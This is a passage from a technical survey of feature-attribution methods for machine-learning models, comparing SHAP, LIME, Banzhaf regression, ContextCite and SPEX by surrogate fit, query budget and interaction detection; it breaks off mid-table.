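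Zhang and colleagues tested how well a surrogate matches the model as inputs move away from the full input. They masked up to a given number of features and measured the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the surrogate's prediction and the model's output. They used sentences from film reviews in SST-2, with words as features, and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 16 regions.

| Most features masked | SST-2, SHAP | SST-2, LIME | ImageNet, SHAP | ImageNet, LIME |
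|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.242 |
| 2 | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.235 |
| 4 | 0.147 | 0.104 | 0.231 | 0.235 |
| 8 | 0.187 | 0.114 | 0.294 | 0.290 |
| Any number | 0.214 | 0.132 | 0.312 | 0.326 |

SHAP's error grows by a factor of more than 2.5 on both data sets. On SST-2, it starts below LIME's but soon rises above it. On ImageNet, SHAP's error is half LIME's when only one region is missing, and the two are about equal when any number may be missing. So the method that looks more faithful can depend on how much of the input the evaluator removes.

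One response is to test the surrogate with the same weights used to fit it. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which applies Shapley values to the settings of a learning algorithm, does this with a "Shapley-weighted" R². This score measures how well the surrogate fits the masks that the Shapley regression weights most heavily, so it doesn't measure how well the surrogate predicts the model when half the input is missing.

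### Level, slopes and interactions

An additive surrogate's error on random masks has three sources. The predictions may be too high or too low on average, which is a level error and depends on the constant φ₀. Individual features may get too much or too little credit, which is a slope error. The rest comes from interactions. When a coin flip decides whether to keep each feature, the three add up exactly:

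1 − R² = [ (ḡ − f̄)² + ¼ Σ (φᵢ − βᵢ)² + U ] / V

Here ḡ is the surrogate's mean prediction, f̄ is the model's mean output, βᵢ is the Banzhaf value of feature i, U is the mean squared error of the best additive surrogate, and V is the variance of the model's output. The factor ¼ is the variance of a single coin flip.

The three-feature model that needs A, B and C shows how large each part can be. Over the eight masks, the squared errors of the exact Shapley surrogate add up to 5/3, compared with 7/8 for a constant prediction of the mean. Its R² is therefore 1 − (5/3)/(7/8), or −0.90. The squared errors of the leave-one-out surrogate add up to 7, so its R² is −7.

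The next table splits these scores into their parts and adds a ten-feature model that outputs 1 only when all ten features remain. Subtracting the three losses from 1 gives R², apart from rounding.

| Surrogate | Loss from level | Loss from slopes | Loss from interactions | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Three features* | | | | |
| Banzhaf | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Shapley | 1.29 | 0.05 | 0.57 | −0.90 |
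| Shapley, new constant | 0 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Leave-one-out | 3.57 | 3.86 | 0.57 | −7 |
| Leave-one-out, new constant | 0 | 3.86 | 0.57 | −3.43 |
| *Ten features* | | | | |
| Banzhaf | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Shapley | 255 | 25 | 0.99 | −280 |
| Shapley, new constant | 0 | 25 | 0.99 | −25 |

With three features, nearly all of the Shapley surrogate's avoidable error comes from predicting too high on average. Each feature is present in half of the masks, so the surrogate's mean prediction always lies halfway between the outputs on the empty and the full input. Here that is 1/2, but the model's mean output is 1/8. Changing the surrogate's constant from 0 to −3/8 makes the two means equal and raises R² from −0.90 to 0.38, close to the 0.43 of the best additive surrogate. The attributions stay at 1/3 each, so a reader who sees only the attributions can't tell the two versions apart.

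Changing the constant helps leave-one-out much less, because its attributions are four times the Banzhaf values. It also doesn't raise the Shapley surrogate's score above zero when the model has ten features. Only one of the 1,024 masks then produces any output, so each feature's Banzhaf value is 1/512, while its Shapley value is 1/10. Adding pairs of features improves the score, but Faith-Shap with pairs still scores about −45 on this model by Tsai and colleagues' formula.

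### Why longer inputs can do so much worse

LIME and Banzhaf regression reach about 0.6 even on the longest reviews, so much of the film-review classifier's behaviour is additive. It is very different from the extreme case of a model that works only when nothing is missing. But a small level error can still produce a very negative score when there are many features.

Suppose a model's output is f = x + 0.2x(1 − x), where x is the share of a review's words that remain. The output is 0 for an empty review and 1 for the full one. With half of the words it is 0.55, slightly more than the 0.50 an additive model would give. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both equal 1/n for every word, so there is no slope error, and interactions have almost no effect. The Shapley surrogate's only real error is that its mean prediction is 0.50, while the mean output is about 0.55.

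| Number of words | R² of exact Shapley values | R² with a new constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.02 | above 0.999 |
| 1,500 | −14 | above 0.999 |

The gap of about 0.05 barely changes with review length, but the variation that R² compares it with shrinks. Random masks of a long review nearly all keep close to half of the words, so the model gives nearly the same output on all of them. The standard deviation of the output falls from 0.16 with ten words to 0.013 with 1,500. The gap therefore grows from about a third of the standard deviation to nearly four times it, which is enough to push R² below zero.

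This closely resembles the SPEX results, where SHAP fell steeply with the length of the review and the methods with a free constant did not. The same effect probably explains much of SHAP's decline, assuming that the SHAP surrogate used the output on the empty input as its constant, as the Shapley regression requires. Sampling error may also contribute, since a budget of 43,008 queries is only about 29 queries per word for a 1,500-word review, so the estimated Shapley values must contain some error. Real reviews also have words that push the output in opposite directions, which makes it vary more than in the example and weakens the effect.

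Rescoring SHAP with a new constant would show how much of the −17.31 comes from the level. *Explaining by Removing* gives the constant for the Banzhaf fit as the mean output minus half the sum of the attributions, and the same formula corrects the level for any other attributions. An evaluator could estimate the constant from only 20 extra random masks. On average, the remaining level error would be one twentieth of the combined error from slopes and interactions, and it would lower R² by about 0.03 in the three-feature example.

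### Does a negative score matter if the aim is to divide credit?

People who use Shapley values can reply that they want to divide up a model's output, not predict its outputs for half-empty inputs. If a bank's model gives an applicant a 70% chance of repaying a loan, compared with 30% for the average applicant, it is reasonable to want an explanation that divides all 40 points among income, debts and employment. In the three-feature example, the Shapley values add up to 1, the whole difference between the full and the empty input. The Banzhaf values add up to 3/4, which leaves a quarter of the output unassigned.

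Dividing credit this way also has a formal justification, because the Shapley value is the only attribution with four properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full and empty inputs, features that the model treats alike get equal credit, a feature that never changes the output gets none, and the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their attributions. None of these properties requires good predictions on random masks. Tsai and colleagues go further and present Shapley values as the most faithful linear approximation to the model, which is true under the Shapley weights. Kang and colleagues say that Shapley values are not faithful, which is true under equal weights, so they disagree with Tsai and colleagues mainly about what "faithful" means.

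The defence works for someone who only wants to divide credit. Most users also want to know which features matter most, and the answer can be tested against the model. The removal scores in the SPEX paper test this better than R² does, because they use the surrogate only to choose which features to remove together. Changing the surrogate's constant or doubling every attribution would not alter that choice, so SHAP's level and overall scale could not lower its score. On long inputs, SPEX beat all the additive methods on this test.

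That result suggests that additive methods miss some influential combinations of features. It doesn't show that Shapley values rank features badly, because the comparison was with SPEX and not with a random order. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up to SPEX, left SHAP out because its R² was below zero. It kept LASSO, a sparse linear regression, as the only additive baseline, including in the removal test. A negative R² is a weak reason to leave SHAP out of a removal test, since a level error can make R² negative without affecting removal. It is still unknown whether SHAP's ranking is useful on these data sets.

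### A limit on exact attributions

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a different kind of limit, which applies even when the attributions are exact. It concerns how the output changes when a feature moves slightly from its present value. For example, a loan applicant may ask whether a slightly higher credit score would help.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its mean output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both properties, while LIME and plain gradients do not.

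Suppose a model's only feature is a credit score, the baseline score is 500, and the applicant's is 700. One such model's output rises steadily from 0.2 at 500 to 0.5 at 700 and keeps rising. Another's rises from 0.2 at 500 to 0.6 at 650, then falls through 0.5 at 700. A complete method must give the credit score 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 in both cases, but a slightly higher score would help the applicant under the first model and hurt under the second. With one feature there are only two masks, and the surrogate predicts both perfectly, so an explanation can have an R² of 1 without showing whether a small change in the feature would raise or lower the output.

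Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this can happen for any attribution and any pair of local behaviours. A rule that uses a feature's attribution to answer "rising" or "falling" has one worst-case chance of being right on rising models and another on falling models. If the attribution is complete and linear and the rule uses nothing else, these two chances add up to at most 1, which is what a coin flip achieves (1/2 + 1/2).

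The theorem applies only if the feature can vary continuously around its current value and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question. The possible models must also be varied enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. If the user knows that the model is linear, the theorem doesn't apply, and the attributions do reveal the model's behaviour.

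The theorem is about the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the methods do better on real models, using ten neural networks for each of five tabular and three image data sets. They used each method to infer whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, SHAP used 500 sampled masks and 100 training examples to fill in missing features, so a tiny query budget is not the obvious explanation. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing.

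The theorem doesn't directly cover text, where a word is either present or masked, but a similar problem arises there. A model that needs all three of the words A, B and C has the same Shapley values as a model that needs any one of them, so you can't tell from those values alone whether removing just A will change the output.

The attributions are already exact, so more queries on the same masks can't help, but queries that directly test what the user wants to know can. In the credit-score example, one query at 710 would probably answer that question. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many such queries are needed to find out whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, assuming the output never changes faster than the feature. By their formula, five random queries near the original input have at least a 92% chance of detecting a single feature's effect. For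 ten features that may change together, the formula gives roughly 20,000 queries.

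## How many queries does an additive explanation need?

The SPEX results used tens of thousands of queries per input, more than most users can run. With fewer queries, attributions also contain sampling error, which can push R² below zero even for a method that would score well with more. If a coin flip decides whether to keep each feature, a short calculation shows that the expected R² rises above zero at about n/ρ² queries (the break-even budget). Here n is the number of features and ρ² is the additive ceiling, the highest R² that any additive surrogate can reach on that input. In the notation of the error formula above, ρ² = 1 − U/V. An input with 100 features and a ceiling of 0.5 needs about 200 queries.

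### Averaging the outputs with and without each feature

The simplest way to estimate a feature's Banzhaf value is to average the model's output over the sampled masks that keep the feature, then subtract its average output over the sampled masks that remove it. The same m queries can be used to estimate the values of all n features. The expected score can be derived in three steps.

1. About half of the masks keep any given feature, so each mean averages about m/2 outputs. The outputs have variance V, so each mean has a variance of about 2V/m.
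2. The attribution is the difference between the two means, so its variance is about 4V/m.
3. By the error formula, slope errors lower R² by ¼ Σ (φᵢ − βᵢ)² / V. With n features, each with an expected squared error of 4V/m, the loss is n/m.

The best additive surrogate scores ρ², so

expected R² ≈ ρ² − n/m

which is zero at m = n/ρ². Estimating the constant costs roughly another 1/m, which is too little to matter here.

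Averaging wastes queries because the output changes caused by all the other features add noise to its estimate of each feature's effect. Even if a model with 100 features is perfectly additive, averaging needs about 100 queries to do as well as a constant prediction.

### Regression, and why budgets just above n are the worst

Least-squares regression fits all the attributions together, so it can allow for the other features, and only interactions count as noise. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give an exact formula for its expected error when the inputs follow a normal distribution. In their theorem, variables that the regression leaves out act just like random noise, which is the role that interactions play here. Rewritten as R², the formula for budgets of at least n + 2 queries is

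expected R² ≈ 1 − (1 − ρ²)(m − 1)/(m − n − 1)

This is zero at m = 1 + n/ρ², almost the same break-even budget as for averaging.

The next table applies the formulas to an input with n = 100 and ρ² = 0.5. It also includes ridge regression and the correlation between the averaging surrogate's predictions and the model's outputs.

| Queries | R², averaging | R², plain regression | R², well-tuned ridge | Correlation, averaging |
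|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −4.5 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 50 | −1.5 | −0.26 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 100 | −0.5 | −∞ | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 110 | −0.41 | −5.1 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 150 | −0.17 | −0.52 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 201 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Plain regression gets much worse between 50 and 110 queries. With 50 queries, many sets of attributions match all the outputs exactly, and the method that Belkin and colleagues analyse picks the set with the smallest norm, which keeps its predictions moderate. With 100 or 110 queries, there is little or no choice left. The regression then has to use additive attributions to fit outputs that contain feature interactions, which such attributions cannot represent, and some features hardly vary independently in the sampled masks.

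Suppose every mask except one either keeps both words A and B or removes both. The difference between their attributions then depends on that single query, and any interaction that affects it adds errors of opposite sign to the two attributions. With more queries, more masks separate A from B, and these errors average out.

These formulas are approximations. The regression formula treats masks as normally distributed and interactions as independent noise, but each feature in a real mask takes one of only two values, and the same mask always produces the same interaction. With real masks, the −∞ at 100 queries would therefore be a finite, though possibly very large, negative number.

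An expected score can also differ a lot from a typical one. In the earlier example of a model that needs all ten of its features, a set of 100 random masks misses the full input 91% of the time. The surrogate then predicts 0 everywhere and has an R² just below zero. The expected R² is about −0.09, almost entirely because of the 9% of sets that include the full input.

The SPEX results give a rough idea of ρ² on real inputs, because Kang and colleagues used so many queries that sampling error hardly lowered Banzhaf regression's scores. According to the formula, the reduction was about 0.015 even on the longest film reviews.

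| Data set | Features | Approximate ρ² | Break-even queries per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | words | 0.59–0.84 | 1.2–1.7 |
| HotpotQA | sentences | 0.38–0.53 | 1.9–2.6 |
| DROP | words | 0.29–0.48 | 2.1–3.4 |

A 50-word DROP paragraph with a ceiling of 0.29 would need about 170 queries to break even, and a 1,500-word film review with a ceiling of 0.59 would need about 2,500. These ceilings are averages over many inputs, and an individual input with a much lower ceiling would need more queries. Breaking even is a low standard, because the explanation then predicts no better than a constant. In the 100-feature example, regression needs about 300 queries to reach half of the ceiling, and averaging needs about 400.

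### Penalties and sparsity

A penalty on large attributions removes the collapse near m = n. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared attributions to the error it minimises, and LASSO adds λ times the sum of their absolute values. As λ grows, both methods shrink every attribution towards zero and the surrogate approaches a constant prediction, which has an R² of about zero. With the best choice of λ, the expected R² therefore cannot be much below zero at any budget. It falls towards zero when there are too few queries.

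*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves a stronger result for ridge regression on normally distributed inputs, which is that with the best λ, the expected error never rises as the sample grows. If kept features count as +1 and removed features as −1, the paper's formula for the best λ becomes n(1 − ρ²)/ρ², which is 100 in the example above. The same guarantee holds for any larger λ, so a penalty that is too strong is safer than one that is too weak. The paper also gives a case with non-normal inputs and uneven noise in which more data makes even the best ridge regression worse. Masks are not normally distributed and interactions are uneven, so the guarantee does not strictly cover attributions. The argument that a well-tuned R² stays near or above zero still applies, because it doesn't depend on the distribution.

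λ is hard to choose because its best value depends on ρ², which the user doesn't know. The usual solution is to fit the surrogate on some of the queries and test it on the rest. With 20 or 30 queries in total, the resulting choice of λ is unreliable.

Ridge regression still has to estimate n numbers. If only s of the features matter, LASSO can work with far fewer queries, on the order of s log n. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) takes this result from a textbook on high-dimensional statistics and notes that it applies to coin-flip masks because each feature is kept or removed independently. For s = 5, s log n is about 23 with 100 features and 35 with 1,000, so ten times as many features require only about one and a half times as many queries. The result leaves out a constant factor, so 23 queries may not be enough.

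A user who already knew which five features mattered could run plain regression on those alone and break even at 1 + 5/0.5 = 11 queries. LASSO needs more queries because it also has to find the five. Sparsity doesn't help averaging, which also gives a noisy attribution to each of the 95 features that don't matter.

### Correlation beats chance sooner than R²

At small budgets, much of what averaging gets wrong is the size of the attributions. The predictions of the best additive surrogate have a variance of ρ²V, but sampling error raises the variance of the averaging surrogate's predictions to about (ρ² + n/m)V. Their covariance with the model's output stays at about ρ²V, because the errors are as likely to point one way as the other. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

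expected correlation ≈ ρ² / √(ρ² + n/m)

which is positive at every budget. With ρ² = 0.5 and as many queries as features, averaging has an R² of −0.5 but a correlation of 0.41. Shrinking every attribution to a third of its size would raise the R² of the same explanation to about 0.17 without changing its ranking of the features.

Random attributions for 100 features have an average correlation of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.07 in this example. Averaging reaches a correlation of 0.21 with only 20 queries, about three standard deviations above chance, although its R² is −4.5. Plain regression with 110 queries, just above n, has a correlation of only about 0.20, no better than averaging with 20, so its R² of −5.1 reflects a poor ranking as well as a wrong scale.

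### ContextCite: 32 queries for 166 sentences

Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed ContextCite to trace a statement in a language model's answer to sentences in its source documents. For each random mask, ContextCite deletes each sentence with a probability of one half, measures the model's probability of producing the original statement, and converts it to log-odds. It then fits a LASSO to the log-odds from all the masks. In 2024 they tested it with 32, 64, 128 and 256 masks, mainly on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. The average input had 32 sentences for news articles, 42 for HotpotQA and 166 for the Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, where the longest had 872.

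The ContextCite paper uses two scores: the fall in the statement's log-probability after removing the one, three or five top-ranked sentences, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs on random masks. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on both scores, and larger budgets could improve it. In a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, ContextCite with 32 masks also beat the other methods.

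The formula for averaging implies that an input with 166 sentences and a ceiling of 0.5 would need about 330 queries to break even on R². ContextCite did well with a tenth as many, partly because neither of its scores depends on the size of the attributions, and probably also because few sentences mattered. In one example, two of 98 sentences accounted for most of a statement about the weather in Antarctica. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also counted the sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two, and found few even in long documents. That count misses redundant sentences, as leave-one-out does.

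They also found that LASSO predicted unseen masks accurately after fewer queries than plain regression. On the news articles, part of that advantage may not come from sparsity. Each article has about 32 sentences, so 32 masks is close to the worst possible number for plain regression, and any reasonable penalty would have helped.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues set the LASSO penalty to 0.01 for every input, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same value to attribute outputs to single tokens. Yet in ContextCite's published examples, the largest attribution is 34.3 for one news summary and 0.04 for one answer about an Australian politician. A penalty that suits the second example is probably far too weak for the first, so ContextCite's R² could still fall below zero on some inputs. A mistake in scale would not show up in its rank correlation.

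In a removal test, ContextCite found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few masks. Such a test is better evidence against KernelSHAP's rankings at small budgets than a negative R² would be. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words from DROP as features, the rank correlation was lower than for sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words, which would raise s, or that words interact more strongly than sentences, which would lower ρ². The SPEX results support the second explanation, because additive surrogates stayed below 0.5 on DROP even with thousands of queries.

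ContextCite takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, but the same 32 queries can be used to explain every statement in the answer. Each query returns the probability of each token in the answer, so the user only has to fit a new LASSO for each statement.

### Long documents where 1,000 queries found nothing

In *Focus-LIME*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to find the individual words behind yes-or-no answers about legal contracts (the CUAD data set) and scientific papers (Qasper). The main obstacle, which they call "attribution dilution", is that when a document has thousands of words (one of their contracts has 6,000), sampling noise spreads over all of them and hides the few that matter.

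Their remedy uses a smaller open model to narrow the search. LIME first scores whole paragraphs on the small model and keeps the highest-scoring ones, then does the same for the sentences within them, until the remaining region is short enough. The large model then receives versions of the document in which only words in that region are masked. The table shows the resulting AOPC scores, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the small model.

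| Model and documents | LIME on the large model, 1,000 masks | LIME on the small model, 10,000 masks | Focus-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, contracts | 0 | 0 | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek V3, contracts | 0 | 0 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4o, papers | 0 | 0 | 0.287 |
| DeepSeek V3, papers | 0 | 0 | 0.287 |

Using the large model for the narrowing as well gave similar scores, between 0.273 and 0.535, so the small model saved queries with little loss of faithfulness.

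A shortage of queries is probably only part of the reason for the zeros. With 6,000 features, 1,000 queries and a ceiling of 0.5, averaging would still have a correlation of 0.20 despite an R² of about −5.5, so its ranking should be somewhat better than random. Using ten times as many masks on the small model didn't help either, but those explanations describe the small model's behaviour, which may be why they failed on the large ones.

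The masks are a likely cause. If a coin flip decides whether to keep each word, a ten-word clause survives intact in only about one in 1,000 masks. Almost every query then gives the model a contract with no readable clause on governing law, so no single word changes the answer much. In the formula, this means ρ² is very low. Restricting the masks to a short region reduces n and keeps the rest of the document readable.

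The zeros may also reflect how the score was calculated. Deleting even irrelevant words usually shifts a probability a little, so a score of exactly zero in every case suggests that the evaluation registered only changes in the yes-or-no answer or rounded small values to zero. Liu and colleagues did not include a random order in this comparison, but deleting a hundred random words from a 6,000-word contract would seldom change the answer. A random order would probably score close to 0 too, so LIME was probably no better than chance.

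### Leave-one-out and saturated outputs

Leave-one-out can perform at chance even without sampling error. *RoPE-LIME* tests it on HotpotQA with AUROC, the probability that a sentence that human annotators marked as supporting the answer gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one. Chance is 0.5. The alternative, Sparse-K, removes several sentences at once and fits a regression.

| Sentences | Leave-one-out | Sparse-K |
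|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 4–5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 6–8 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| 9–11 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 12 or more (24 examples) | 0.57 | 0.82 |

These figures measure plausibility, not faithfulness. If a model answers from memory or from a sentence the annotators did not mark, a faithful explanation would get a low AUROC. The Sparse-K column also shows the best of several settings on the same examples. For eight sentences, the best setting appears to use about 19 masks, roughly twice as many queries as leave-one-out.

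*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, November 2026) audited small decision models, which write no text and return a probability for each allowed answer in a single pass. For one of them, the 0.8-billion-parameter Tev1, the audit tested faithfulness directly by comparing word rankings on 60 sentence pairs from e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, and on 40 synthetic emergency-room notes. LIME and KernelSHAP had up to 512 masks per explanation. The table shows comprehensiveness, where higher is better.

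| Task | Random order | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, three options | 0.195 | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.658 |
| e-SNLI, yes or no | 0.156 | 0.466 | 0.569 | 0.563 |
| Emergency notes, three options | 0.056 | 0.433 | 0.464 | 0.453 |
| Emergency notes, yes or no | 0.052 | 0.382 | 0.455 | 0.422 |

The methods that mask many words at once did best on every task, but leave-one-out was far above chance and achieved 76% to 95% of KernelSHAP's gain over a random order. Leave-one-out needs only 45 queries for one of the notes, which has 44 words. Here, the reduction in queries is large compared with the loss in faithfulness. On sufficiency, leave-one-out was slightly better than LIME for both e-SNLI tasks. It also agreed best with the words that human annotators had highlighted, whereas in *RoPE-LIME* it did poorly against human labels.

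The e-SNLI results also show that a surrogate with a low R² can still rank words better than chance. On the yes-or-no questions, KernelSHAP's surrogate had a median R² of 0.028 on its own weighted masks, so it explained almost none of the variation in the model's output. Yet removing the words it ranked highest lowered the probability by 0.563 on average, compared with 0.156 for random words.

Leave-one-out has the most trouble when the output is saturated, meaning the probability is already close to 0 or 1. Delaunay gives the example of two cues that support the same answer. Removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of evidence, but lower the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. In a note about a stroke patient, a larger Tev1 model gave a probability of 0.987 that the patient needed immediate care, and removing any single word changed it by less than 0.01. Leave-one-out's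 top five words included "glasses" and "insistence". LIME and KernelSHAP ranked words such as "droop" and "slurred" near the top, because some of their masks removed several symptoms together.

Delaunay planted rules in the questions to check the rankings against a known answer. For example, one rule was that a note containing the code word "saffron" must count as an emergency. The next table shows the share of top-ranked words that were code words, pooled over six models and including only cases where the model followed the rule.

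| Rule | Random order | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Both of two code words | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Either of two code words | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Any of three code words | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.97 |

When any of three code words is enough, LIME does worse than leave-one-out even though it uses far more queries, probably because it gives more weight to masks that keep most of the note. A code word changes the answer only when the other two are missing, which happens in a quarter of coin-flip masks but in only about 1% of masks that remove a tenth of the words. KernelSHAP also gives high weight to masks that keep very few words, where a single code word can determine the answer. Masking many words at once therefore helps only if the method gives enough weight to masks that remove the redundant words.

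Delaunay ran KernelSHAP on log-odds with the same masks and found no consistent improvement on ordinary text, even though log-odds do not flatten out near 0 and 1. Using log-odds also made almost no difference to the rankings under the two redundant rules, where KernelSHAP on probabilities was already close to perfect.

The audit doesn't establish how few masks would have been enough, because it measured removal scores for LIME and KernelSHAP only at the full budget. On ten inputs, it also compared KernelSHAP's rankings at smaller budgets with those at 1,024 masks. For the questions with several options, the rank correlation was 0.67 with 128 masks, 0.79 with 256 and 0.84 with 512, so the words' ranking was still changing well after it can beat chance.

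## When do methods that model interactions repay their extra queries?

An additive explanation stops improving once it reaches its ceiling. In the earlier example with 100 features and a ceiling of 0.5, going from 1,000 queries to 10,000 would raise regression's expected R² only from 0.44 to 0.495. A surrogate can score higher if it has terms for features that act together. But identifying which features interact takes queries, and there are far more groups of features than single features.

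### What the ceiling leaves out

The Fourier expansion shows what an additive surrogate misses. It writes the value function as a sum with one term for every group of features T:

f(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|, summing over all groups T

The factor (−1)^|S ∩ T| is 1 if the mask keeps an even number of the features in T and −1 if it keeps an odd number. The Fourier coefficient F(T) measures how strongly the model's output depends on whether that number is even or odd. For the empty group, F(T) is the model's mean output, and for a single feature, it is −½ times the feature's Banzhaf value.

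If a coin flip decides whether to keep each feature, the factors for different groups are uncorrelated. The variance of the model's output is therefore a sum of squares:

V = Σ F(T)², summing over all groups T except the empty one

An additive surrogate has terms only for single features, so its ceiling ρ² is the share of V that comes from single features. A surrogate with terms for all groups of up to d features has a ceiling equal to the share of V that comes from those groups.

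In the model that outputs 1 only when A, B and C all remain, all eight coefficients have the same size, 1/8. Seven of them belong to non-empty groups: three single features, three pairs and one triple. The ceiling is therefore 3/7 for an additive surrogate, 6/7 if it also includes pairs, and 1 if it includes the triple as well.

The larger groups contribute more on some real inputs than on others. Kang and colleagues found that adding groups of up to four more than doubled R² on the shortest HotpotQA inputs. In their tests on film reviews of 8 to 15 words, R² was already 0.84 without interactions, and adding pairs raised it to 0.96.

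### Why a full list of interactions is so expensive

The obvious approach is to give every group up to some size its own term. The number of terms grows roughly like n^d:

| Largest group | 15 features | 100 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 15 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Two | 120 | 5,050 | 500,500 |
| Three | 575 | 166,750 | 167 million |
| Four | 1,940 | 4.1 million | 42 billion |

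Estimating any one coefficient is cheap. A method can subtract the mean from each output, multiply by the group's factor of 1 or −1, and average the results. The variance of this estimate is about V/m, whether the group has one feature or five. But the errors add up across terms, so for a surrogate with p terms

expected R² ≈ (ceiling for groups of up to d features) − p/m

With p = n, this is the earlier formula for averaging. The break-even budget grows in proportion to p, and so like n^d.

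Regression uses queries better, but it still needs more queries than the surrogate has terms. Suppose an input has 100 features, an additive ceiling of 0.5 and a pairwise ceiling of 0.8. By the regression formula from the previous section, the pairwise surrogate overtakes the additive one only at about 8,400 queries. If triples raise the ceiling to 0.9, a surrogate with triples overtakes the additive one at about 208,000 queries.

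Sparsity weakens this link between terms and queries. When few terms matter, the number of queries that LASSO needs grows only with the logarithm of n^d, which is d log n. The computation still has to include every term, though, and 100 features form 79 million groups of up to five. Kang and colleagues recommend fitting all the terms directly with LASSO when n and d are small, and observe that a LASSO on Fourier terms typically beats Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap. For unpenalised regression, *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives a computing time proportional to p²m. With 100 features and the same number of queries, going from pairs to triples multiplies that time by about a thousand.

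Shapley interactions can need more queries than Banzhaf interactions. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) studies an estimator that samples masks, with every mask size equally likely, and averages the weighted model outputs. With n features and m queries, the estimator's worst-case variance for a group of k ≥ 2 features grows like n^(k−1)/m for the Shapley interaction index and like 4^k × √n/m for the Banzhaf one. For triples among 100 features, the numerators are 10,000 and 640.

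### How SPEX finds interactions without listing them

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, chooses its masks so that a decoder can work out which groups of features matter. It starts with b random masks and combines them in all 2^b possible ways, keeping a feature if an odd number of the masks being combined keep it. With b = 8, SPEX queries the model on all 256 resulting masks and computes the Fourier transform of the outputs.

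The result is 256 numbers, or bins. Many groups of features have the same pattern of 1s and −1s on these masks, so their coefficients fall into the same bin and we see only their sum. This is called aliasing. With 100 features, each bin holds the sum of about 5 × 10^27 coefficients. If nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, many bins contain a single large one, and the bin's sum is almost equal to it.

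SPEX then has to identify the coefficient's group. It repeats the 256 queries, flipping the same set of features in every mask so that those kept are removed and those removed are kept. The coefficient stays in the same bin and keeps its size, but its sign changes if the group contains an odd number of the flipped features. If the group is "never" and "fails", for example, flipping only "never" reverses the sign, while flipping both words leaves it unchanged. With 100 features, SPEX uses 40 different flips, and the resulting signs form a signature for the group.

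Some signs will be wrong because the smaller coefficients in the bin act as noise. Kang and colleagues therefore take the flips from a BCH code, which is an error-correcting code. The standard decoder recovers the group if its number of features plus the number of wrong signs is at most t, which they set to 5. It can therefore recover a pair despite three wrong signs, but it can recover a group of five only if every sign is correct. They also use a slower decoder that tries several corrections of the least certain signs and can sometimes exceed this limit.

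SPEX does this with C = 3 separate sets of starting masks, because two large coefficients that share a bin in one set will probably fall into different bins in another. In the message-passing step, SPEX subtracts each coefficient it identifies in one set from the matching bins in the others. This can leave another coefficient alone in its bin, so SPEX decodes again and repeats the process until it finds no new coefficients.

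SPEX needs about C × 2^b × t × log₂ n queries. For 100 features and b = 8, the formula gives about 25,500. The actual number is 31,488 because BCH codes come in fixed sizes, though Butler and colleagues round it to 20,000. The number of queries depends mainly on how many important interactions there are. Doubling the number of features adds only 3,840 queries, whereas adding 1 to b doubles both the number of bins and the total number of queries.

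### How much SPEX gains

The next table compares SPEX with LIME and the largest Faith-Banzhaf surrogate that Kang and colleagues could run. All three had the same large query budgets as in the earlier comparison with SHAP.

| Data set | Features | LIME | Faith-Banzhaf (largest group) | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 0.83 | 1.00 (four) | 1.00 |
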